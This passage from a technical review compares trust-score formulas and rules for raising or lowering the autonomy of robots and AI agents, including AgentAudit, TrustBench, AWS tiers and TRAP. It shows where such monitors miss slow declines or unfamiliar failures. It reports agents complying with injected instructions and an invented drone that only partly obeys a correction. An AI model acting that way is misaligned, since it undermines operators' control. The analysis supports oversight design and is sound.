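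The Ericsson score has the same limit by design. Each penalty p runs from 0 to 100, and the formula subtracts their weighted sum from the initial 100 points:

score = max(0, 100 − (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅))

The penalties cover drift from the approved settings, access to equipment outside the tool's permitted scope, worse network performance after the tool's changes, inconsistent recommendations, and logged anomalies. The largest default weight is 0.3, so no single penalty can subtract more than 30 points. Monitoring starts only below 70, so a tool with no other penalties stays fully trusted however bad one signal gets. In one illustration, a scope violation subtracts 15 points, so a tool that accesses equipment without permission would still score 85.

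Sharma and colleagues chose a linear sum mainly for its transparency. Operators can see how many points each kind of evidence takes off the score, which matters when several companies share a network and have to agree on how the score works. Operators can also add a new signal without rebuilding the formula, although the weights must sum to 1, so every new signal makes the old ones count for less. Sharma and colleagues ran functional tests of a software prototype as well as a simulation.

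Hariri and Fischer (2026), in *Trust-Aware Output Management for Physical Neural Network in Cloud-Continuum Systems*, use a weighted sum for physical neural networks. These compute with the behaviour of a material, such as light in a photonic device or living nerve cells, so their outputs can be noisy or go out of date. Each output gets a score

T = αc + β(1 − σ) + γ(1 − d) + δf

where c is confidence, σ is noise, d is drift and f is freshness, which decays exponentially with the output's age. All four run from 0 to 1. The default weights are 0.25 each, which Hariri and Fischer call a neutral reference and do not claim to be optimal. The system accepts an output at 0.75 or above and rejects it below 0.35. Anything in between goes to a nearby server, which compares it with outputs from other devices.

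Hariri and Fischer's system accepts an output with the worst possible drift if its other three signals are perfect, because its score is then exactly 0.75. The system overrides the score only when data on noise, drift or freshness are missing. It then sends the output to the server, because a high score could otherwise hide the missing measurement.

They tested the scheme on synthetic data, with 20 random seeds. Accepting everything gave an unsafe acceptance rate of about 61.5%, and the score cut this to about 5.0%. Some of that improvement came from accepting less, since a system that accepted nothing would have reached zero. But when the share of accepted outputs was held roughly equal, the four signals together still beat confidence alone. Without freshness, the score still accepted unsafe outputs at a steady rate even when outputs were very old, because none of the other signals measures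 age. This is decent evidence that several signals are better than one, but it does not show that adding them is the best way to combine them.

### The weighted sum with a cap

*AgentAudit* caps its total score so that nine good component scores can't offset a very low one. The total is a weighted sum of ten components, but it cannot exceed 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. Tool faithfulness means that the agent's answer matches what its tools returned, and execution integrity means that the agent worked in the expected way. Security has a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with zero for security and 100 for everything else would get 92 without the cap but gets 30 with it.

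Designers have to decide which components can trigger the cap. In *AgentAudit*, the two components with the largest weights cannot trigger it. One of them, instruction integrity, falls to near zero when an attacker's instructions replace the user's. *AgentAudit* gives it a weight of 0.15 because a failure there invalidates every later stage, but that failure alone would lower the agent's score only from 100 to 85.

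A cap also makes the total score change abruptly at the threshold. If every other component scores 100, an agent with a security score of 30 gets a total of 94.4, while an agent with 29.9 gets 30. Several of the component scores depend on a language model's judgment, so a small change in its ratings could move the total by 64 points.

In the benchmark, the cap limited GPT-5's score to 30 on two of nine tasks, a jailbreak and an email that contained hidden instructions. The model's mean over the nine tasks was still 80.6, because averaging across tasks lets high scores offset low ones, the problem that the cap had solved within each task.

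Three runs with scores of 90 or 91 also received the label "Unsafe_Compliance", which is for agents that understand a malicious instruction and carry it out. The label looks wrong for two of them, which were on a trip-planning task that served as a harmless control. The third was on the email task and scored 91, so either its label or its score must be wrong. The benchmark had 45 runs, one for each model on each task. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all of them, including its own, and came first. The designers say the weights still need calibration. The framework scores an agent only after it has finished, so the study did not test whether the score could control an agent while it was working.

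### The minimum

Under a minimum, no strong signal can make up for a weak one. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes this rule for military AI agents. The resulting Control Quality Score measures how well people can control the agents, which is a different thing from how reliable the agents are:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

The six measures are:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of an instruction matches what the operator meant
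- how much a correction changes its behaviour
- how closely its beliefs agree with the operator's
- how much of its budget for irreversible actions is left
- how recently it synchronised with the operator
- what share of a group of agents still responds and behaves coherently

The mission continues normally when the score is above 0.8. Between 0.6 and 0.8, people monitor it more closely, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Two stricter levels apply below 0.4.

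Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes an adversary plants false sensor data, three drones wrongly believe there is a target, and the belief measure falls to 0.64. Five minutes later the commander tells the drones to ignore the target, and one only partly complies. The six measures are then 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. The score is the lowest of these, 0.58, so the drones lose the right to take irreversible actions. An equally weighted average would have been 0.87 after the deception, which counts as normal, and 0.78 after the partial refusal, which only calls for closer monitoring.

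The drone's score of 0.58 is the belief measure alone, because the score is the minimum of its signals and can't distinguish one weak signal from five. Sahoo claims that 0.58 reflects the compound effect of two measures falling together, but the score would have been the same if the drone had obeyed perfectly.

Taking the minimum requires no weights, but the result still depends on how engineers scale each signal. The disobedient drone made 40% of the change the commander intended. Sahoo divides this 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67, but uses the same measure undivided at the start of the mission. Without the division, it would have been the lowest of the six signals here and set the score at 0.40.

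#### False stops

The main drawback of taking the minimum is that any one signal can stop the system for no good reason. With Sahoo's numbers, for example, the commander's dashboard raises an alert about the irreversibility budget only when less than 30% is left. But when 45% is left, the score can be no higher than 0.45, so the drones are already restricted even though nothing has gone wrong and no alert has appeared.

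Noise has the same effect. Suppose each signal on the hospital robot gives a falsely low reading on 2% of trips, independently of the others. With one signal, the robot stops needlessly on 2% of trips. With six, it stops needlessly on 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, of trips. At 20 deliveries a day, that is more than two false stops. Staff who have to rescue a robot that often may start to override it without looking.

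Sahoo's scenario involves no experiment, so it gives no false-stop rate, but Hariri and Fischer saw a similar effect in simulations. Their server combines outputs from several devices only if the output furthest from the median is close enough to it. As they added devices, fewer sets of outputs passed, because at least one output was more likely to be too far from the median.

A weighted sum tolerates such noise. If glare on the floor of the robot's usual corridor briefly lowers familiarity from 0.95 to 0.05, the sum falls from 0.965 to 0.785 and the robot correctly keeps going. But the flood produced the same three readings, so no formula that uses only these numbers can get both cases right. The weighted sum gets the flood wrong, and using the minimum instead fixes that but gets the glare wrong.

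Taking more readings can reduce false stops. If the robot takes three readings of each signal and acts only when at least two are low, the false-stop rate for each signal falls from 2% to about 0.12%, and for six signals together to about 0.7%. The extra readings cause a short delay, which is usually acceptable for a delivery robot that can slow down while it looks again. This works only if the errors are independent, which they aren't when, for example, a smear on the lens spoils all three readings.

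### Keeping the signals separate

Engineers can also keep the signals separate, as a vector. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, describe TrustBench, a tool that checks an AI agent's action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. The tool returns a score for each dimension of trust, such as whether the citations are sound and the information is recent, along with a verdict of proceed, warn or block. It can also name the fault, such as a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

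The verdict still requires some way to combine the scores. If every signal sᵢ has to reach its own cutoff θᵢ, the rule is a minimum in another form, since all the signals pass exactly when

min(s₁/θ₁, s₂/θ₂, …, sₙ/θₙ) ≥ 1

It therefore produces false stops in the same way, but the vector lets the response depend on which signal failed. Low health can send the hospital robot to its charging station, while low familiarity can prompt a call to a person. The hospital can also treat novelty as a separate limit on autonomy.

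In its evaluation, TrustBench combines its signals into a composite score, with a weight of 0.3 for the agent's confidence and 0.7 for the checks made at the time of the action. It first corrects the confidence using a curve learned from earlier answers. If an agent's answers have usually been poor when it claimed 90% confidence, a new claim of 90% counts for less.

On benchmark questions about medicine, finance and general facts, corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally, whereas the full TrustBench system reduced them by 87%. "Harmful" here includes false statements in answer to general-knowledge questions. Because the test started from actions already known to be harmful, it shows how many bad actions TrustBench stops but little about how many good ones it also stops. The evaluation reports high task completion but does not give a rate.

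### Counting the same fault twice

A dirty camera can lower the hospital robot's confidence, health and familiarity scores at once, and a weighted sum then penalizes the robot three times for one fault. The sum also counts three good readings from the same camera as three independent reasons to trust the robot, which is the more dangerous error.

Sharma and colleagues at Ericsson group penalties that follow from the same action on the same piece of equipment within 60 seconds, and count only the largest in each group. In their simulation, 23.4% of events produced such linked penalties. Compared with adding up every penalty, grouping lowered the mean penalty from 18.7 to 14.2 points and unnecessary changes of state from 0.31 to 0.19 per event. The share of tools that wrongly lost all trust fell from 4.1% to 1.8%.

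Grouping can also discard useful evidence. The faulty antenna tool, for example, fell to 69 points and was monitored more closely. If the rule had grouped its penalties for drift and for worse network performance, only the larger would have counted, and the tool would have kept 79 points and full trust. The drop in performance added to the evidence of drift by showing that the drift had begun to do harm.

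The rule also misses some double counting. When a tool loses points, every tool that depends on it loses half as many. If the bad input then makes a dependent tool's own recommendations drift, that tool loses points again for the same cause.

Double counting matters more in some systems than in others. Hariri and Fischer's server already gives noisy outputs less weight when it combines them, so they removed noise from the reliability factor used in the same step. The corrected formula had the lowest average error of the seven they tried, but only by a small margin. *AgentAudit* has an uncorrected overlap. A badly chosen tool lowers the tool selection score and can also lower the execution integrity score, which depends partly on which tools the agent chose.

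When a trust score is the minimum of several signals, adding a duplicate of one signal can lower the score only if the duplicate is noisy, because it is then one more reading that can be falsely low.

### Where the weights come from

No data from a deployed system support the weights in any of these proposals. Ericsson's weights are illustrative, *AgentAudit*'s have yet to be calibrated, and TrustBench's split of 0.3 and 0.7 reflects the view that checks at the time of the action are more reliable than confidence. Such settings may also work less well in a new field. When TrustBench's designers applied one field's checks to questions from another, harm rates were 25% to 35% higher in relative terms.

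The choice of weights can decide whether the robot stops. If the hospital moves 0.1 of weight from reliability to familiarity, the robot's score in the flooded corridor drops from 0.785 to 0.692 and the robot stops. With equal weights, the score is 0.66. Equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on which signals the engineers included. For example, a second health sensor would double the influence of health.

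The nominal weight can also be misleading. Reliability has the largest weight in the hospital robot's score, but its useful range is narrow. A drop from 0.98 to 0.90 means five times as many failures but lowers the score by only 0.04. Health has a smaller weight, but a drop from 0.95 to about 0.82 lowers the score by the same amount, and the cause might just be a low battery.

The hospital could instead fit the weights to outcomes by logging every signal on every trip and using logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best predict an intervention. Unlike the 0.785, the result would be an estimated probability. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten interventions per weight, so three weights need about 30. The robot's record has 8, and at its current rate, 30 would take 1,500 deliveries. Even that many might not be enough to set the weight on familiarity,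 which matters most in the flood. If nearly all the deliveries went through ordinary corridors, familiarity would hardly vary in the data, and the regression could not determine how much a reading of 0.05 should count.

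## Choosing thresholds and rules for raising and lowering autonomy

A trust score changes what a robot or AI agent may do only when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers have to decide where to set the thresholds, how much evidence to require before raising or lowering a system's autonomy, and whether a person must approve the change.

### Chow's rule

The threshold for acting alone depends on how much a failure costs compared with asking for help. Let p be the chance that the system succeeds by itself, F the cost of a failure, and D the cost of deferral, which means passing the decision to a person or a fallback. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F, so it is cheaper than deferral when

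(1 − p) · F < D

or, rearranged, when

p > 1 − D/F

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), is the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. The system classifies an input only if p, the probability that its most likely class is correct, reaches a threshold. If a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A trust score therefore has to be accurate near the threshold but can be rough elsewhere.

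Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital needs one minute to approve a trip, and staff need 20 minutes to put a failed delivery right. Letting the robot work alone saves staff time if fewer than 1 in 20 trips fail, so it needs a success rate above 95%. The lower bound on its success rate is 96.4%, so the hospital can let it work alone. If the hospital counts near misses as failures, the lower bound is 92.8% and the robot still needs approval. The lower bound is 98.3% for trips without a lift but only 73% for trips with one, so the robot could work alone on trips without a lift and ask for approval on the rest.

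The policy with the lowest average cost uses the mean estimate of p, here 0.978, rather than the lower bound. The lower bound adds a margin because the record is short. For this robot, the two lead to different decisions only when a failure costs between about 28 and 45 times as much as an approval.

Chow's rule assumes that the fallback never fails. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) corrects the rule for a fallback that succeeds with probability q, which lowers the threshold to q − D/F. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) assumes a fallback that never fails and chooses a limit on how uncertain a robot may be before it defers. At low cost ratios, the best limit was 1.0, which let the robot act on every prediction. At a ratio of 20 to 1, the best limit was 0.236, and the robot deferred often.

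#### Different costs for different mistakes

A system whose mistakes differ greatly in severity needs more than one threshold. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assigned illustrative penalties of 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. With these penalties, the classifier should defer to an expert when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1% for a predicted safe day or 33% for a predicted warm day. A hospital robot could likewise require much more certainty to treat a corridor as clear than to treat it as blocked.

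Low thresholds of this kind are hard to apply because the system has to estimate small risks accurately. Yu and colleagues trained a model on six groups of signals to predict the classifier's errors. The model ranked risky cases slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but the resulting decisions led to a loss of 0.567 units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to that confidence alone. The model had to estimate risks of around 1% from 1,195 examples, about 98 of which were errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* points out that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

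#### Thresholds that nobody chose

An AI agent that decides for itself when to ask a person also has a threshold, even if nobody set one. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this threshold in eight language models. Each model read how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of a given kind, then made a prediction about one such case, such as whether a lender would approve a loan. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The threshold was the stated accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

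GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B had thresholds of about 54%, so they would act on only slightly better than even odds. Four other models had thresholds of about 91% or more. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano, for example, had a threshold of 91%.

If a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, Chow's rule is to escalate when the chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between answering and escalating in 64.7% of cases by default, and in 87.1% when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave it the cost ratio and allowed longer reasoning. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost from a stated accuracy, after which it chose correctly in every case except one exact tie. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model substituted its own unreliable estimates and chose correctly in only about 84% of cases.

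Overconfidence effectively lowers the threshold. If an agent overestimates its success rate by 3 percentage points, a nominal threshold of 95% lets it act alone at a true rate of 92%. It is safer for software outside the agent to apply the threshold, using a success rate estimated from the agent's record.

### False and missed reductions

Relying on the full record lowers autonomy too slowly. If the hypothetical robot's failure rate jumped from 2% to 10%, its lower bound would take roughly 80 more deliveries, or four days, to fall below 0.95. The hospital could react sooner by using a shorter window, for example by lowering the robot's autonomy level once it has failed 3 of its last 50 deliveries.

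Such a trigger can make two mistakes. A false reduction lowers the autonomy of a system that is working normally, and a missed reduction leaves a deteriorating system at its old level. For a true failure rate f and independent deliveries, the chance of exactly k failures in 50 is

C(50, k) · fᵏ · (1 − f)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k deliveries fail. At a failure rate of 2%, the chances of zero, one and two failures are 36.4%, 37.2% and 18.6%. That leaves about an 8% chance of three or more, so the trigger wrongly lowers the level of a normal robot in about 8% of windows. At a failure rate of 10%, it fires in about 89% of windows and misses the other 11%.

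| Failures in 50 that trigger a reduction | Fires at a 2% failure rate | Fires at 5% | Fires at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 or more | 26% | 72% | 97% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 46% | 89% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 24% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 10% | 57% |

The robot completes a window of 50 deliveries every two and a half days, so at an error rate of 8% per window, it would wrongly lose a level about once a month. If the hospital checked the last 50 deliveries after every trip instead of once per window, false reductions would be more frequent, because there would be more opportunities for three failures to fall close together by chance.

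The staff times used in Chow's rule can help the hospital choose between triggers. A normal robot working alone takes up 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 minutes of staff time per trip, while approval takes 1 minute, so a false reduction that lasts 50 trips wastes 30 minutes. A robot in poor condition, with a 10% failure rate, takes up 2 minutes of staff time per trip when working alone, so a missed reduction wastes 50 minutes over the same number of trips. If the robot is in poor condition in one window out of ten, a trigger of 3 wastes an average of 2.7 minutes per window and a trigger of 4 wastes 1.7. If it is in poor condition half the time, a trigger of 3 wastes 4.0 minutes and a trigger of 4 wastes 6.5. The best trigger therefore depends on how often the robot deteriorates, which the hospital may not know at first.

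A longer window reduces both kinds of mistake. Lowering the level after five failures in 100 deliveries gives about 5% false reductions and catches a 10% failure rate about 98% of the time, but the window covers five days. Keeping separate records makes the wait longer, because a robot that makes two lift trips a day needs 25 days to complete 50. A single injury should lower the level at once.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes triggers of this kind on Microsoft's cloud network, where AI agents diagnose and repair faults. If the failure rate for one category of incident exceeds a threshold within a set period, the agent drops to a lower level of autonomy for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to giving advice. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents without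 a person and take unnecessary action in under 5% of cases. These are Microsoft's own figures, and Malik does not give the thresholds or the length of the periods, so outsiders cannot work out how often the system lowers autonomy unnecessarily or fails to lower it when it should.

### Hysteresis and waiting periods

With a single threshold, a score that hovers around it makes the autonomy level switch back and forth. Hysteresis prevents this by requiring a higher score to gain a level than to keep it. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design guide from Amazon Web Services, sets the two scores five points apart on a scale of 0 to 100.

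| Tier | What the agent may do | Score to enter | Lost below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 Probation | Read and list data | Every agent starts here | n/a |
| T2 Supervised | Also write data; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3 Trusted | Execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4 Autonomous | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

If an agent's score moves back and forth between 90 and 92, a single threshold at 91 would make it gain and lose full access repeatedly. Under the AWS rule, the agent drops to T3 once and stays there until its score reaches 96.

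The score covers the last 50 actions and is a weighted sum of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Accuracy has a weight of only 25%, so an agent that failed every task could still score 75 and stay in T3. The agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor or if the software detects an attempt to plant instructions in its input.

#### How long to wait

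To promote an agent, AWS requires its score to stay above the entry threshold for the entire 50-action window. Even if that amounts to 100 actions without an error, the lower bound on the success rate is only about 97%. By Chow's rule, this justifies letting the agent act alone when an error costs up to about 34 times as much as a check. That may be enough for opening support tickets but not for deleting customers' accounts, which T4 also allows. AWS offers its numbers as a starting template and gives no supporting data.

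The waiting period depends on how much worse a failure is than having to ask for approval. If a failure is F/D times as bad, the rule of three requires at least 3 · F/D tasks without a failure before the system can act alone. At 20 to 1, that means 60 tasks. If a failed delivery of emergency blood is 200 times as bad as asking for approval, the robot needs at least 600 deliveries of that kind without a failure.

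Most published waiting periods have no such basis. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least 3, 5 and 8 work cycles before successive promotions. If a cycle contains five tasks, the longest wait yields only 40 results, which is too few even at 20 to 1. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) traces one suggested cutoff (95% approved without changes) to an article that reports no measurements to support it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that teams first decide what difference in performance would justify wider authority, then calculate how many observations they need to detect it. Even if every result so far has been clean, an action may have too few results to qualify on its own record.

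Evidence for a promotion also has to match the new permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that qualifies to trade small amounts of a few liquid assets but still may not borrow money, trade derivatives or transfer funds. No number of small trades would show that it can do those things safely. Under this proposal, expired evidence doesn't count toward a promotion either. A rule that uses hysteresis depends on the agent's earlier levels, so the operators must store those levels somewhere protected rather than rely on the agent to report them.

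### Slow increases, fast decreases

Most of these proposals make autonomy harder to gain than to lose. An unnecessary reduction wastes some staff time, while an unjustified increase can cause harm before anyone notices. Increases are also rare enough for a person to review each one, but a reduction may be needed when no reviewer is available.

Older work on robots is less strict about this. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), both the operator and the robot's software can change the level of autonomy. The operator relies on judgment, while the software uses a running measure of performance.

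#### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, specify both directions in detail for AI agents that learn from one professional. Each skill has its own state:

- Pre-L0: the agent observes people at work and produces nothing.
- L0: it writes drafts, and a person reviews all of them.
- L1: it prepares outputs for use, and a person approves each one before it has any effect.
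- L2: it works alone under continuous monitoring, and a person handles exceptions.

The move to L0 needs only a person's authorization after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate in a window W of consecutive outputs:

ρ(W) = outputs in W that a person corrected / all outputs in W

If Wₜ is the latest window, the agent moves up when all of these hold:

- C1: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), so the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
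- C2: ρ(Wₜ) is at or below a fixed limit.
- Q1: a large enough share of outputs reaches a minimum quality score. This condition applies only if the team has a validated way to score quality.
- H = 1: a person has authorized the promotion.

A skill moves down automatically when ρ rises above a separate limit, or when the agent's uncertainty about an unfamiliar input is too high. To move back up, it must meet all the conditions again, including getting a new authorization.

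Under C1, a consistently perfect agent never gets promoted, because it cannot improve on the zero corrections it needed three windows ago. An agent can also meet C1 by luck. With windows of 50 outputs and a steady correction rate of 2%, the latest window has fewer corrections than the earlier one about 35% of the time. Chow's rule depends on how good the system is now, which C2 measures but C1 does not. Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested how well their software measures and restores output quality, but it did not test promotions or demotions.

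*Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) requires a person to authorize every increase in autonomy, but not reductions. It also lists signs that review has become a formality: approvals within seconds, evidence that nobody opens, and a whole quarter without a rejection. If these signs persist, the agent can no longer gain permission to run the task under review unattended. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks to catch reviewers who have stopped reading the evidence.

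#### The draft on fast reduction and slow restoration

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a general version of this asymmetry. It is an individual draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has no formal standing with the IETF.

In the draft, a failed check immediately raises the assurance an agent needs for that class of action by one level, for example from acting alone to waiting for a person's confirmation. The requirement can drop one level only after the share of passed checks has stayed above an upper threshold for a set number of evaluation cycles. While the share is between that threshold and a lower one, the requirement stays the same.

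Two passages describing this rule conflict. In one, the requirement rises after a single failure. In the other, it rises when the pass rate falls below the lower threshold, which would have no purpose if one failure were always enough.

Reacting to every failure also penalizes systems that fail occasionally in normal use. Suppose the hospital robot, with its 2% failure rate, lost a level after every failure and regained one after 50 clean deliveries in a row. It has only a 36% chance of completing 50 deliveries without a failure, so it would regain about 0.57 levels for each one it lost. Although it is good enough to work alone at 20 to 1, it would fall to the lowest level and spend most of its time near it. It would break even if it regained a level after about 34 clean deliveries in a row. Zagarella acknowledges that a long waiting period can make recovery from a false alarm disproportionately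 slow, but leaves its length to the people deploying the system.

### The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, measured what an asymmetric rule does over time. Their Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP) first computes a readiness score

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

from trust T, operational stability S and contextual risk R, each between 0 and 1. Five cut points, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the score into six bands that correspond to levels 0 to 5. An agent with T = 0.70, S = 0.75 and R = 0.20 has a score of 0.535, which corresponds to level 3.

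At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these cases that fits:

1. If the score has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the level drops at once to the one that matches the new score, unless it is already lower.
2. If the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level's band, the interval counts toward a promotion. After three such intervals in a row, the level rises by one and the count starts again.
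3. Otherwise the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

Shihab and colleagues chose the weights and cut points without calibrating them on data. With these values, the score can never exceed 0.80, but promotion to level 5, the top level, requires 0.85.

Shihab and colleagues compared TRAP with four other policies on 100 simulated traces, each with 100 values for trust, stability and risk. The values hold steady until interval 40, when trust and stability drop and risk jumps, and they begin to recover at interval 60. The most useful comparison is with a symmetric rule, which needs three consecutive readings beyond the margin to lower the level as well as to raise it. A static policy keeps the starting level throughout. Of the other two, one applies TRAP's rule to trust alone and the other applies it to risk alone.

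#### A sudden fall

When conditions deteriorated in one step, the score fell by about 0.31 on average. TRAP lowered the level in the same interval on all 100 traces. The symmetric rule reacted on only 98 traces and took two intervals longer. During the 20 intervals of poor conditions, TRAP kept the level higher than the score supported (excess authority) for 0.81 intervals on average, compared with 9.79 for the symmetric rule. The symmetric rule did worse partly because its margin prevents it from ever lowering the level if the score settles just below the edge of a band.

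TRAP also raised the level sooner once conditions improved, after 10.72 intervals on average instead of 17.14, but this is less of an advantage than it seems. Both policies use the same rule for promotions, so TRAP probably rose sooner because it had fallen further, and the next level up from a low one requires a lower score. The measure also records only the first step up, not the return to the original level. TRAP made 55.5% of its promotions during recovery while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% for the symmetric rule. As expected, requiring more evidence delayed recovery. When Shihab and colleagues increased the required number of consecutive readings from two to four, the average wait rose from 9.48 to 11.74 intervals.

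#### A slow decline

In a later, exploratory experiment, Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of 20, with excess authority.

| Policy | Sudden | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

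TRAP's advantage disappeared because it lowers the level only when the score falls fast. A fall of 0.31 over 20 intervals averages about 0.015 per interval, far below the trigger of 0.10, so case 3 keeps applying and the agent keeps its level however low the score gets. When the fall was spread over 10 or 20 intervals, TRAP didn't lower the level on any trace and did no better than the policy that never changes the level. Over 5 intervals, it lowered the level on only four traces, where random variation had produced a single drop larger than 0.10. The symmetric rule compares the score with a fixed edge, so it also reacted to slow declines, though later.

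Shihab and colleagues predicted that excess authority would increase as the decline slowed, but it decreased. In a slow decline, the score takes longer to fall below the level the agent holds, so fewer of the 20 intervals count as excess.

A trigger sensitive enough to catch the slowest decline would also fire constantly on noise. Even in stable conditions, random variation in risk alone can move the score by up to 0.03 from one interval to the next, twice the average step of that decline.

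Shihab and colleagues suggest combining a trigger for a sharp drop with one for a score that is too low for the current level, but they have not tested the combination. If the second trigger were the symmetric rule, excess authority in a slow decline would presumably last close to that rule's 10 intervals out of 20, rather than 16 to 19. For the hospital robot, a trigger of 3 failures in 50 deliveries already works like the second kind, because it counts failures regardless of how quickly the rate rose. A slowly wearing wheel would eventually set it off, but the hospital would still need a faster trigger for a flood.

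#### Different levels under identical conditions

Because TRAP stores the current level and the count, two agents in the same condition can have different permissions. In one example, both agents have T = 0.68, S = 0.76 and R = 0.16, which gives a score of 0.536, but one is at level 0 and the other at level 3. Shihab and colleagues constructed histories leading to 50 such conditions and found a spread of three levels at every one. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the conditions that recurred also appeared at two or more levels, even when the researchers grouped the conditions finely.

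Part of this difference would disappear if the score stayed at 0.536, because the rule would raise the first agent to level 2 within six intervals. The first agent would then stay at level 2, since promotion to level 3 requires 0.55, while the second agent could keep level 3 indefinitely. Under any rule with hysteresis, an agent's level depends to some degree on its previous level as well as its score. Under the AWS rule, for example, an agent with a score of 93 may be in T3 or T4, depending on which it held before. An operator therefore can't infer an agent's present condition from its level alone and also needs to see the current score.

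These results describe the rule, not any real agent, because the three signals are random numbers and the levels carry no actual permissions. All the traces also come from one random stream. The experiments cover sudden drops and steady declines but not repeated or partial ones. Excess authority is measured against TRAP's own score, so the measure would record none if a real agent's score stayed high while its work got worse.

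## Why a high score can miss failures on unfamiliar inputs

A trust score can stay high while a system's work gets worse, because engineers can calculate the score only from logged outcomes. The problem is most extreme for unfamiliar inputs, which may have no logged outcomes.

### The argument from missing evidence

A success rate is an average over the situations in the record, and each situation counts as often as it occurred. The hypothetical hospital robot made all 400 of its deliveries along dry corridors, so flooded corridors have no effect on its 98%. Suppose the hospital owns two robots with identical records, but one would stop at the edge of floodwater and the other would drive in. Both have a success rate of 98% and a lower bound of 96.4%, and any formula that uses only their records will give them the same score.

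The score reflects the flood only after the robot has failed there and somebody has logged the failure. Four failures in a row would lower the bound only to about 95.2%, still high enough for the robot to work alone. The faster trigger of 3 failures in 50 deliveries could still let the robot enter the water three times.

The argument is weaker in a place that never changes, because the 400 deliveries would be a fair sample of the robot's future work, including the occasional surprise, and 98% would be a sound forecast for the next few hundred trips. But when the robot reaches the water, the hospital needs to know its chance of success on this trip, given the flood, and the overall average doesn't estimate that.

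### Late labels and unnoticed failures

Failures can go unrecorded for months. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly and illegally drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped to let children on or off. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, an incident in Atlanta prompted Austin's school district to review its bus footage, which showed violations going back to the first week of classes in August. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the US road-safety regulator to Waymo, cited 19 documented cases on 24 November.

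When Waymo announced a software recall in December, it said in the same statement that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). That figure can be accurate even if the cars illegally pass school buses, because a count of crashes leaves out passes that hit nobody. The violations continued after the recall and reached 23 in Austin by late January (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The regulator opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, in November 2026 (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

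These cars encountered school buses often. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says that they safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. At that volume, two dozen known violations would barely change an average, even if someone had labelled each one the same day. Misplaced confidence also did not cause every violation. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a case in which the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

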